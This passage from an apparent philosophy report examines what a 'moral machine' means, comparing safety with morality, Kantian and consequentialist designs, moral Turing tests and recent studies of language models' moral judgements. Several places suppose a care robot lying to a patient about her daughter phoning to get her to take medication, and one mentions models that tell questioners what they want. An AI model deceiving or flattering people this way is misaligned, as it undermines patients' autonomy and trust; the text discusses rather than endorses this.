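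Allen suggests a better standard when he asks what a machine would need in order to make decisions that a human moral agent would endorse. A person can endorse the robot calmly stating the risk but object to it claiming to be worried. "Correct" then means that someone could rightly have the machine behave this way. The definition still mentions a moral agent, but that agent is the person who approves of the behaviour. Susan Anderson similarly says that people determine driverless cars' decisions by giving them rules, and that people will be accountable for the results.

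Fox's definition also leaves moral agency undecided if computing "in a morally responsible way" means being quick enough and not using ruinous amounts of energy. He does bring in agency when he asks whether there could be any moral machines at all. He worries that if morality comes from human cognition, a machine could only repeat judgements it had learned from us, not make its own. But his definition doesn't require a machine to make its own judgements. A machine that repeated ours could qualify if they always led to responsible actions.

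The definitions can therefore leave out moral agency, as long as the people who use them accept what replaces it. An engineer loses nothing, and a regulator may benefit, because certifying a robot as moral in this sense gives its manufacturer no grounds for blaming the robot. But anyone who wants to praise the robot as they would praise a nurse will need a different definition.

### Whether safe machines would be enough

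If a definition of "moral machine" removes every suggestion of agency, "moral" may add nothing to "safe". In 2019, van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that engineers should build safe machines and stop trying to build moral ones. As Formosa and Ryan report the argument, an automatic lift door can hurt someone by closing on them, but the remedy is a sensor, not moral reasoning. Nearly every machine can hurt someone, even a toaster, so the ability to cause harm is not enough to show that a machine needs ethics.

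Other critics made a similar point about one of Winfield's experiments, in which a virtual robot tried to stop avatars from falling into a hole and couldn't save them all. They said a more capable robot would do better, but a more ethical one would not.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also conclude that we should restrict where machines work if they are too complex for anyone to predict. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes moves its designers can't foresee, but these do no harm because it can only play Go. Robbins later developed the idea using the example of a dishwasher, which doesn't hit anyone with the dishes because it washes them inside a box. He suggests that driverless cars might need their own zones, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

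Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster but think that some machines need more than safety. They describe three kinds of case, and add that in each it must also be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate to leave the judgement to a human being:

- The machine could allow harm by doing nothing. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull them out either.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would when there wasn't enough medicine for everyone.
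- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medication.

The river example is the least convincing. Many ordinary safety devices act to prevent harm. A sprinkler puts out a fire that it didn't start, and nobody calls it a moral machine in the sensitivity sense. If engineers can build a robot that pulls people out of rivers, they can think of it as another safety device, like a lifebelt but more elaborate.

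The triage nurse is a better example, because "be safe" doesn't tell anyone which patients should get the medicine when there are ten patients and six doses. Making the robot more capable wouldn't help. But the hospital could set the order of priority in advance and have the robot follow it. The robot would then have operational morality, and the moral choice would belong to the hospital. So the example shows that the people who set up the machine have to think about more than safety, but it doesn't yet show that the machine has to do any weighing itself.

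The strongest case against replacing "moral" with "safe" is the patient who refuses medication. A robot built only for safety would try to make sure she always took her tablets. Her right to refuse them isn't a matter of safety, so the Andersons' rule scores it separately. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could widen "safety" to cover violations of autonomy and privacy, but then "safe" would mean much the same as "morally acceptable", and they would no longer be recommending an alternative to "moral".

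If the considerations vary too much to list the right responses beforehand, some of the weighing has to happen in the machine. Functional morality and the Andersons' criterion therefore involve more than safety, and so do some of Brophy's criteria, such as context sensitivity and moral imagination. His criteria of systemic resilience and corrigibility are closer to what safety engineers already want. Whether Fox's definition involves more than safety depends on what "morally responsible" means. If it means only "harmless to humans", his moral machine is just a safe machine.

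Restricting where machines work reduces the number that need moral sensitivity, but Formosa and Ryan point out that restrictions also have moral drawbacks. Confining driverless cars to special zones would leave everyone outside them exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins might prefer to keep a person in charge of difficult cases. They give the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack. The operator makes the decision, so Corti doesn't have to make a moral judgment. This arrangement often works well, but it won't work for the care robot when the patient refuses her tablets. The robot has to decide whether to tell the nurse, and it can't ask the nurse to make that decision without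 revealing the refusal.

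## How the choice of moral theory affects the answer

The care robot can't hand its decision to the nurse, so its makers have to give it a way to weigh the patient's wishes against her health. Moral philosophers offer three main kinds of theory. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done. Kantians, following Immanuel Kant, hold that an act is right if it fits principles that a rational being could will everyone to follow. Virtue ethicists start from good character and hold that the right act is the one a person with virtues such as honesty and courage would do.

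### Moral theory as grammar

In a post for the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, Segerdahl suspected ethicists of taking a shortcut by treating moral theory as a kind of grammar for decisions. They could then define a moral machine as one that follows the accepted theory, without thinking further about what the phrase means.

A sentence is grammatical or not regardless of who produces it. When a parrot says "The nurse is here", a linguist can check the grammar without deciding whether parrots understand English. If moral decisions were like this, we could check the robot's decisions against the theory and ignore the question of agency. Segerdahl doesn't mention this consequence of the comparison.

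But English speakers mostly agree about which sentences are grammatical, and linguists can test a proposed grammar against that agreement. Moral theories, unlike the grammars of English and Swedish, are rivals, because they give different verdicts on the same act. Suppose the robot could get the patient to take her tablet by falsely telling her that her daughter had phoned to ask her to. A consequentialist might approve of the lie if it did no other harm, while a Kantian would probably condemn it. An engineer could still label the robot "moral according to consequentialism", much as a sentence can be grammatical in Swedish. That label would tell buyers which theory the robot follows, but most of them would want to know whether it ought to lie.

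### Gordon's list

John-Stewart Gordon's *Building Moral Robots* (2019), the article that prompted Segerdahl's post, describes two pitfalls for programmers. They can avoid the first, beginners' mistakes in ethics, by learning more about the subject. The second is that experts disagree about which moral theory is right, so even a well-read programmer has to choose one. Segerdahl asks whether we should let programmers choose for themselves, which would put utilitarian and Kantian cars on the same streets.

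Gordon thinks that relying on a single theory would bias the robot. He therefore proposes a binding list of shared prohibitions. As long as the robot obeyed them, it could draw on several theories to solve moral problems.

Moral theories may not agree on any binding prohibitions. Many consequentialists think no kind of act is wrong in every conceivable situation, since any act might sometimes prevent something worse. They could still accept a list of forbidden acts as a policy for robots if they think a robot allowed to make exceptions would make too many bad ones. A Kantian could accept the same list because she thinks the acts are wrong in themselves. Their agreement on what to forbid is probably enough for a regulator, even though their reasons differ.

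But a robot that keeps to the list may not be moral in any sense that interests its owner. A switched-off robot keeps to it perfectly, and so does a pillbox. If the list covers only what robots do, a robot could also keep to it while the patient lay on the floor with a broken hip, so keeping to it doesn't even guarantee that the robot is harmless. At most, the list makes a robot moral in the design sense. Amanda Sharkey, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, has complained that people often call robots "moral" or "ethical" for behaviour that has more to do with safety.

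The list also doesn't settle whether the robot should report the patient's refusal, because no major theory forbids every report or every silence. The robot would have to use the latitude Gordon allows it, and if it weighs considerations in doing so, it could be moral in the sensitivity sense. But its makers would need some rule for balancing the theories when they conflict, and a consequentialist and a Kantian are likely to disagree about that rule too.

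### Three challenges for anyone who builds in a theory

Stenseke (2025) argues in *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, that disagreement is only one of three challenges, because morality is multifaceted and hard as well as contentious.

Morality is multifaceted because different sciences explain different parts of it. A biologist may trace fairness and altruism to the advantages of cooperation in small groups. A psychologist may study how quick emotional reactions combine with slower reflection, and a sociologist how institutions and power shape what people count as moral. Stenseke thinks these levels influence one another, so we can't reduce morality to one of them. This counts against defining a moral machine as one that follows a given moral theory, even if everyone accepts the same theory. A robot might apply the theory faultlessly to the facts it has and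 still fail a patient because it can't tell embarrassment from a considered refusal.

People disagree about morality at more levels than Gordon's pitfalls suggest. They disagree about particular cases, such as euthanasia, about the standards behind their judgements, and about what moral judgements are. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that claims like "murder is wrong" are attempts to describe an objective moral reality that doesn't exist, so they are all false. If he was right, no theory could settle which decisions are moral in the way the shortcut requires. Stenseke doesn't think this disagreement justifies giving up, since people have to act despite it. He adds that philosophers design thought experiments to find where theories diverge, which draws attention away from the many ordinary cases in which the same act is best by more than one theory.

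Stenseke uses "hard" mainly to mean that ethical decisions take a great deal of computation. Suppose the robot plans for a month in which the patient might refuse her tablet every day, and each day the robot can either report or wait. There are 128 possible plans for a week, but more than a billion for thirty days, even before the robot considers how the patient and the nurse might respond. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. Stenseke analyses problems from all three kinds of theory and concludes that nearly all are intractable. He thinks they are probably intractable for human beings too.

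The care robot may still be able to handle its own small problem, because a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in many instances, and a program can look for a good plan rather than the best one. But if a moral machine had to follow its theory exactly in every case, there might never be one, for reasons unrelated to consciousness or free will. Stenseke proposes instead that a theory should require an agent to solve only the problems that the agent has the resources to solve.

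He illustrates the trade-offs with a fable about three robots. KantBot immediately dives into a river to save a child, but ruins every surprise party because it refuses to lie. Benthamizer, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, allocates a town's resources fairly, but is still calculating while the town square burns. AristoMatic learns virtues by imitation and takes its idea of courage from reckless thrill-seekers. After their makers upgrade them, KantBot reflects on its principles and becomes slow, while Benthamizer adopts rules of thumb and acts like the old KantBot. Machines built on rival theories may become hard to tell apart by their behaviour when time and memory are limited.

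### The care robot under three theories

A grammar applies to a sentence regardless of who or what produced it. Even if everyone accepted one moral theory, it might not apply to decisions in the same way, because moral theories differ over whether it matters who or what made the decision.

Imagine two makes of care robot. Both keep quiet when the patient first refuses a tablet, and both tell the nurse after a week of refusals. A consequentialist can assess them by their outputs alone, without examining how they work inside. Suppose she counts an unwanted report as 1 unit of harm and a serious illness, which a report would prevent, as 500. If one missed dose carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of illness, waiting causes 0.5 units of harm on average and reporting causes 1, so waiting is better. If a week of missed doses raises the risk to 1 in 50, waiting causes 10 units on average and reporting is better.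 She can conclude that both robots did well.

But she has not yet said that either robot acted rightly. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, points out that when a rock falls and kills someone, nobody says the rock acted immorally. A consequentialist can agree, even though she thinks the death is bad. On her theory, the right act is the best of an agent's alternatives, and the rock had no alternatives to choose between. She may ignore motives when she judges acts, but she can only call an act right if an agent did it. To call the robots moral in the agency sense, she has to ask whether they are agents, as people who hold other moral theories do.

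A Kantian also asks what motive the robots had for keeping quiet. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant denies that his act has moral worth, because he doesn't do it from duty. The makers of the two robots might differ in a similar way. Out of concern for patients' privacy, one maker may have programmed its robot to wait, while the other may have done so because the nursing agency charges for each report. The standard view and the functionalist view disagree, among other things, about whether the robots have any motives of their own.

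A virtue ethicist would look beyond this patient's tablets. She might ask whether the robot is discreet in general, including whether it keeps secrets from a curious neighbour, and whether it can tell when keeping a secret would be neglect. Stenseke quotes Aristotle's remark that the young can be good at geometry but lack practical wisdom, which takes long experience of particular cases. He therefore thinks virtuous machines should learn, and has tested artificial virtuous agents in a simulation of the tragedy of the commons, in which each individual gains by taking more of a shared resource until nothing is left.

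Whether a machine has virtues depends on what a virtue is. If a virtue is a stable disposition to respond well, an engineer can look for it in the machine's behaviour across many situations. If a virtuous agent must also choose good acts for their own sake, as Aristotle held, the engineer can't tell whether the machine is virtuous without knowing whether it makes choices at all.

### Kantian machines

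Kant's emphasis on motive seems to make his theory the worst one for a programmer, but its form is attractive. His supreme moral principle is the categorical imperative. According to one version of it, the formula of universal law, people should act only on maxims that they could will everyone to act on. A maxim is the principle behind an act, such as "I will get a loan by promising to repay it, though I know I can't." If everyone acted on that maxim, lenders would stop believing such promises, and nobody could get a loan by making one.

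A computer might be able to run this kind of test. Thomas Powers suggested in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a consistency test on maxims could sort acts into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory. Roughly, an act is forbidden if its maxim fails, obligatory if the maxim of not doing it fails, and otherwise permissible. In a 2006 article, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, he considers three views of how the categorical imperative works:

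- Mere consistency: the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts.
- Commonsense practical reasoning: the machine can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The care robot might conclude that it should keep a refusal private, and change its conclusion when it notices that the patient is feverish and confused.
- Coherency: the machine deliberates in the way that people revise their beliefs, giving up old commitments that clash with a new one.

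In the version reprinted as *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), Powers says that the central question is whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and that many human beings may do no better. Someone can try to build such a machine without deciding whether it would be a moral agent. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson have continued the project. According to McDonald's *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022), they propose to program machines with a version of Kantian ethics in deontic modal logic, a formal logic of what agents must and may do.

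The machine also needs a maxim to test. Sanwoolu discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong as a legal punishment, unless the court convicted the wrong person. The formula doesn't specify which of these facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu answers that Kant leaves this to practical judgement, and that language models have something functionally equivalent, because they weigh every part of a text in light of the others.

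Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's language model, to apply the categorical imperative to Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. In Gemini's answer, the suggested maxim was to use the oven even though it wasted energy, and Harry could not universalize it. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini generated one on which Harry used the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, and labeled this case trickier.

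Gemini can evidently vary the maxim with the details, but it can't determine which maxim Harry acted on, since that depends on why he used the oven. When a robot acts, there may be no answer to which maxim it acted on. A Kantian can test an explicit rule if the robot's makers wrote one. But if its behaviour comes from training, several maxims may describe what it did, some of which pass the test and some of which fail. The Kantian who tried to set motives aside then needs something like a motive to choose between them.

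Ryan Tonkens challenged the idea of a Kantian machine in 2009. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to build a machine that is rational and free in Kant's sense, it will only follow rules that other people gave it, so it will not be autonomous. If they succeed, they will have done wrong by Kant's standards. The machine would have dignity and deserve respect, yet they would have made it as a tool, and Kant forbids treating such a being merely as a means. Its makers would also owe it rights like ours, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant.

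Anthony Beavers gives another reason not to want to build a Kantian agent. In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, he argues that the moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that can break it, so engineers who wanted a genuine Kantian agent would have to make it capable of immoral behaviour. He concludes that we can't morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour.

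The second horn of Tonkens's dilemma seems hasty. Farmers have often had children partly because they needed help on the farm, but that doesn't show they treated the children merely as means, provided they also raised them to lead their own lives. Engineers could similarly build a machine for a purpose and still let it refuse. White, who also compares engineers to parents, goes much further and argues that the categorical imperative requires us to create fully autonomous machines. Such machines would be hard to sell, since few customers would buy a care robot that was free to leave.

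The first horn of his dilemma shouldn't trouble Powers, who asks only for a simulacrum, but it does show that two Kantians can mean different things by "moral machine". One may mean a machine whose outputs pass Kant's test, and the other a machine that holds itself to the moral law. Only the second Kantian has to know whether a machine could be autonomous before she can say that anyone has built a moral machine.

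### Whether the order depends on the theory

A person's moral theory does not by itself determine whether they can define "moral machine" before deciding whether machines can be moral agents. Some consequentialists define a moral machine by its outputs and leave agency for later, while some Kantians hold that agency must be settled first, but there are exceptions in both groups.

Consequentialists often care about motives. John Stuart Mill wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does right even if he only hopes for a reward, but that the motive makes a great difference to our opinion of the man. Motives also affect what people do later. A carer who keeps a secret out of respect will probably keep the next one, while a carer who only wants to avoid filling in a form may talk once the form is gone. A consequentialist therefore has reason to find out why each robot kept quiet, because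 the one that was saving its owner a fee may start reporting everything when reports become free.

She needs to know what causes the robot's silence, and she can find out by reading the program, or by changing the fee and watching what happens. She can do this without deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. Some consequentialists, though, think malice makes an outcome worse even when it has no further effects. They can't finish assessing a robot's outputs until they know whether the robot is capable of malice.

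Kantians can assess outward conduct. Kant himself distinguished the legality of an act, its outward conformity with duty, from its morality, which depends on the motive. A court can make a debtor pay without making him pay out of respect for his creditor. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not moral agents and still wants to guide them by the formula of universal law. Parents do something similar when they forbid a young child to lie. The rule is useful even though the child may obey it without understanding why honesty matters. This approach constrains the machine morally without holding it morally accountable. A Kantian can therefore define a lawful machine, and engineers can start building one, before settling whether machines can be moral agents.

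The order of the two questions therefore depends more on the sense of "moral" than on the moral theory. In the design sense or the sensitivity sense, members of all three schools can define a moral machine while agency remains undecided. In the agency sense, even a consequentialist has to know whether a machine is an agent before she calls it moral. She can't work that out from her theory of right action, which is compatible with both the standard and the functionalist views of agency. A theory can still affect the criteria for moral agency. A Kantian will probably include the capacity to act from duty, and an Aristotelian the capacity to choose an act for its own sake. But, as with perpetual motion, they can state these criteria without deciding whether any machine could meet them.

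Conversely, we may have to settle whether a machine is a moral agent before we choose a moral theory for it. Sanwoolu reports that Talbot and colleagues argue against holding AI systems to deontological standards. (Deontological theories, such as Kant's, judge acts by duties and not only by results.) They reason that deontology requires moral agency and consequentialism doesn't. If they are right, an engineer who doubts that her robot is a moral agent has a reason to make it a consequentialist, and it may then tell the patient that her daughter phoned.

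But the engineer is a moral agent whether or not the robot is one. If she has a duty not to deceive patients, she can't escape it by having a machine speak for her. When she programs the robot to tell a patient about a phone call that never happened, she deceives the patient just as she would by leaving a false note.

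## What tests of moral competence can and cannot show

An engineer who has decided how a care robot should weigh a patient's wishes against the patient's health will want to test the robot before selling it. Testing also seems to avoid the argument about definitions, because if the robot behaves well in enough situations, perhaps nobody needs to say what "moral" means.

Alan Turing took a similar approach to thinking. In 1950 he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which people couldn't agree how to answer, with one they could answer by experiment. He asked whether an interrogator exchanging written messages with a human being and a machine could work out which was which. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing didn't define thinking or claim that a machine must be thinking if nobody can tell it from a person.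 Someone who believes that thinking requires an inner life can accept any result of the experiment and keep that belief.

### The moral Turing test

In 2000 Colin Allen, who later co-wrote *Moral Machines*, proposed a moral version of the Turing test with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. The interrogator may talk only about morality. If interrogators can't identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion. The test was meant to bypass disagreement about ethical standards, and it partly does, because a Kantian and a consequentialist can both try to identify the machine without agreeing about whether lying is ever right.

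But the test doesn't avoid disagreement about moral agency, because it uses "moral" in the agency sense and assumes a functionalist account on which passing for human in a conversation is enough. A defender of the standard view would reject that criterion whatever the results.

Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a version of the test based on conduct, in which the interrogator reads descriptions of what a person and a machine actually did, with all identifying details removed. They saw that a machine could fail this version because it behaved better than a person would, which would give it away. For example, a robot that was never short with a patient, even at four in the morning, would be easy to recognize.

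Their solution was the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether one party is less moral than the other instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if judges don't find it the less moral of the two.

This solves the problem but brings back the disagreement about ethics that the first version avoided. If the care robot lies about the daughter's phone call and a nurse tells the truth, a consequentialist judge may pass the robot and a Kantian may fail it. The result also depends on which person the machine is compared with, since a machine could do better than a swindler without being very moral.

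Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing a test of moral competence on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or by giving acceptable answers reached through bad reasoning. Imitation also sets the standard too low for a machine that could do better than people. They prefer verification, in which engineers design the system to be transparent, with its norms and the decisions based on them explicitly represented, so that people can check how it will behave. Verification would suit the Andersons' medical adviser, whose rule anyone can read, but it is much harder to apply to a large language model. People must also choose the norms, and so settle what the machine ought to respect, before verification can show that it is moral in the design sense or the sensitivity sense.

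Thomas and Hussain (2023) say in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that the versions of the test examine how well an agent talks about morality but not what it does. This criticism applies to the first version but not to the second, which is about actions. The test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

### Praising an author who doesn't exist

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran the two tests systematically in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. As far as they could tell, no one had done so in the more than twenty years since the tests were proposed. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and recruited a sample of 286 American adults chosen to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

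Each participant read ten pairs of short passages, both explaining why a certain act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, a student on an introductory philosophy course had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers picked the best student passages from those written by 68 students. They kept GPT-4's first answer to each question, limited to 600 characters, and didn't tell it to pass for human.

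In the first part, participants didn't know a computer was involved. They answered ten questions about each pair, including which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, and they could say they had no preference. The researchers scored each participant on each question from −10 (chose the computer every time) to +10 (chose the student every time). The median score was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement, and −1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and being the better person. The difference was not significant for compassion, emotion or bias.

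GPT-4 therefore passed a version of the comparative test, but by a modest margin. The median for virtue was −1, which means that across ten pairs, the typical participant chose the computer one more time than the student.

In the second part, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. GPT-4 failed this test, since the typical participant was right about seven pairs out of ten, and 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they were better, which is just what Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about. But 70 per cent of participants said that the word choice differed, and as many mentioned the length (GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324). A reader can notice these differences without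 any view about the morality of the passages. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes even the higher ratings in the first part to style.

Even if style didn't affect the ratings, the participants' beliefs about authorship might have. All but seven assumed that a human had written both passages. When they called one responder more virtuous, they were using "moral" in the good-agent sense, about a human author who in half the cases didn't exist. If we learn that a friend copied a touching letter of condolence out of a book, we can still think it's a good letter, but we stop praising the friend for it. The participants might likewise have changed their ratings if they had learned that a computer wrote one of the passages, because later in the survey they rated it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious.

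Defenders of the standard view can accept that GPT-4 wrote the better passages, and a larger margin wouldn't change their minds, because they never claimed that only moral agents can write good moral prose.

### Advice from a columnist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. In the study, 900 people recruited online rated both sets of advice. Scientific American, reporting on the preprint, says that they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in how nuanced they found it. In an earlier experiment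 by the same team, people also preferred an older GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary participants, though only slightly.

In this case people rated advice, and "moral" means something different when applied to advice than to an agent. We call food healthy because it is good for the people who eat it, not because the food itself is in good health. Similarly, moral advice is advice that people would do right to follow, a meaning closest to the effects sense. The result could therefore be entirely sound without being evidence about whether GPT-4o is a moral agent.

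Whether the ratings show moral expertise depends on how well 900 raters can judge answers to dilemmas hard enough to send to a philosopher. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that the difficulty of the questions is a reason for caution. If raters can't tell which answer is right, they may choose the one that sounds right. The preprint claimed that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning, but the published article's title claims only perceived expertise, which is what the study measured.

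### Predicting people and choosing a marking scheme

Other researchers compare a model's moral judgements with those of people in general. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, in which GPT-4o and an older model predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated closely with the average ratings of 940 people but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to predict ratings that were too high for good and neutral acts and too low for bad ones.

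Both findings can be true at once. Suppose people rate three acts −3, 0 and 3, and a model predicts −4, 1 and 4. The correlation is about 0.99, although every prediction is wrong.

Perfect predictions wouldn't have made the models moral in any of the five senses. An anthropologist might predict exactly what a village will condemn while thinking the village is mistaken. Even a functionalist would need to see the models use such judgements to guide what they do.

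To test whether a model's judgements are right, the examiner needs a marking scheme, and moral theories supply different ones. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* gives the results of asking two of OpenAI's models for advice on each dilemma 1,000 times:

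| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Other answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, lever | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

A consequentialist examiner would probably rate o1-mini higher, and a Kantian would rate GPT-4o higher because it never recommended the push. An examiner with no moral theory could fault both models only for contradicting themselves when asked the same question again, and even that isn't clearly a fault if both choices are permissible.

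The same difficulty affects tests of whether a model detects the right things. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that language models were more sensitive than people to personal framing (whether someone has to do the harm with their own hands). Many consequentialists would call this a bias, while others would say the models had detected a morally important difference.

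### Performance and competence

In 2026 a group including researchers from Google DeepMind published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. UAB Reporter (2026), a magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains the roadmap by drawing on its co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it does so on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May thinks no current system is competent in this sense, though future ones might be. He objects when researchers credit models with moral expertise that nobody can yet test for.

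A machine is morally competent, as the term is used here, if it is sensitive to moral considerations and also responds to them correctly. A care robot that gave almost no weight to a patient's privacy could still be sensitive to it, but it wouldn't be competent. The roadmap describes three problems in testing for competence.

The first problem is that models may only reproduce what people have written. They are trained on most of the internet, including the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a right answer may show only memorization. Stanford University's course page *Moral evaluations* calls this the facsimile problem. The roadmap recommends new questions designed to expose a model that gives whatever answer its questioner seems to want. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A student on the Stanford course wondered whether we could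 prove that human beings are competent by the same standard. It's a fair question, since people also learn most of their moral views from others.

The second problem is that many features of a case can affect the answer to a moral question, and many more are irrelevant. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A tester should therefore change one feature at a time and see whether the answer changes when it should, and only then. Testers also have to vary the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief open reply.

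The third problem is pluralism, because moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. The authors don't think a better test can solve this, and suggest that different cultures may need their own evaluations. A patient's family may expect the robot to tell them everything in one country and be shocked if it does in another. But an evaluation fitted to a culture reproduces that culture's mistakes. For example, one written by the slaveholding society in which Huckleberry Finn grew up would have failed a machine for helping Jim escape slavery.

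If a model did well on new questions in every format, some defenders of the standard view might reconsider. Keshet, for example, doubts that language models grasp meanings, partly because he thinks their training teaches them only how words go together. The more often a model got unfamiliar cases right for what looked like the right reasons, the harder it would be to deny machines' moral agency on that basis. But someone who denies that machines are moral agents because they aren't conscious would have no reason to change their mind.

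### Marking the reasoning

Several recent tests examine how a model reaches its answer. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, judging how important each is, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing what information is missing. The researchers compared six leading models with laypeople and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the laypeople on the kind of short case that most studies use, but not in a second experiment with new cases designed to make the relevant features harder to pick out. The writer of a standard test case has usually made those features easy to find by leaving out most of what doesn't matter, whereas a care robot would have to notice for itself that a patient had started to slur her words.

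*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models could serve as moral assistants, which help people think through a decision without making it for them. In the paper's scheme, the model first lists the possible actions and their likely consequences. It then works out what abstract values require in this situation. For our patient, respect might require keeping a considered refusal private, and care might require not letting her go a week without her tablets. Finally, the model checks the consequences of each action against those requirements. The paper tests only models that their developers have published for others to run. The results varied a good deal, and the models were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means finding the hypothesis that best makes sense of a case.

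Galatolo and colleagues say that a machine needn't be an ethical agent to give valid moral advice, since the validity of reasoning doesn't depend on where it came from. They therefore need only the sensitivity sense of "moral machine", as Brophy does for his criteria, and no score on their test should change the mind of someone who defends the standard view. But they do assume something about ethics, because they take their marking scheme from a form of virtue ethics in which no specific rule holds everywhere. A Kantian who thinks that some rules do might mark the same answers differently. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize existing tests for relying on a moral "ground truth" and for paying too much attention to verdicts. But examiners who mark reasoning still have to decide which reasons are good.

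Good moral reasoning also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes the ability to analyse what one ought to do from the disposition to do it, and notes that either can occur without the other. A robot might write a good essay on medical confidentiality and then breach it by sending the nurse everything. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but most of what they measure is analysis.

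### Whether the test or the definition comes first

*Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that we can't answer whether AI could improve us morally until we have determined what moral competence is. Existing tests mostly support this. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a questionnaire based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. GPT-4 tended to prefer the kinds of argument that Kohlberg placed in the late stages. It also showed medium competence on a separate index of how consistently it rated arguments by their moral quality. A reader who rejects Kohlberg's stages learns little from either result. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, tests define moral competence in different ways, so they reach different conclusions about what models can do.

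But a tester can start with a rough definition and improve it. Allen, Varner and Zinser gave up their first criterion when they noticed that a machine could fail it by being too good. Our definition of a moral machine, made by Carnap's method, needs a similar correction. A robot that responded in the right direction to every consideration on its list, but was also more likely to report refusals on Mondays, would count as moral. A tester who followed the roadmap and varied the day would find the fault, and we could then add that morally irrelevant considerations mustn't change what the robot does. The test would have supplied part of the definition, but only because we already knew that the day of the week is morally irrelevant.

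Testing can't define "moral machine" in the sense of a machine that is a moral agent. A functionalist and a defender of the standard view could agree that a machine had passed every test and still disagree about whether it was a moral agent, because they disagree about whether passing is enough. Test results could persuade someone like Johansson, who accepts the usual signs of a mind as grounds for treating a machine as if it had one, but only because she had already decided how much weight to give those signs.

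Tests can do more to rule out a machine as a moral agent. Himma thinks that a moral agent must apply moral rules correctly in obvious cases. A model that condemned setting fire to people in a multiple-choice question but allowed it in an open-ended one would fail that condition, whether or not it was conscious. A functionalist could reject it on the same evidence. But the result would apply only to that model, and its successor might pass.

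## Proposals to revise or replace the question of moral agency

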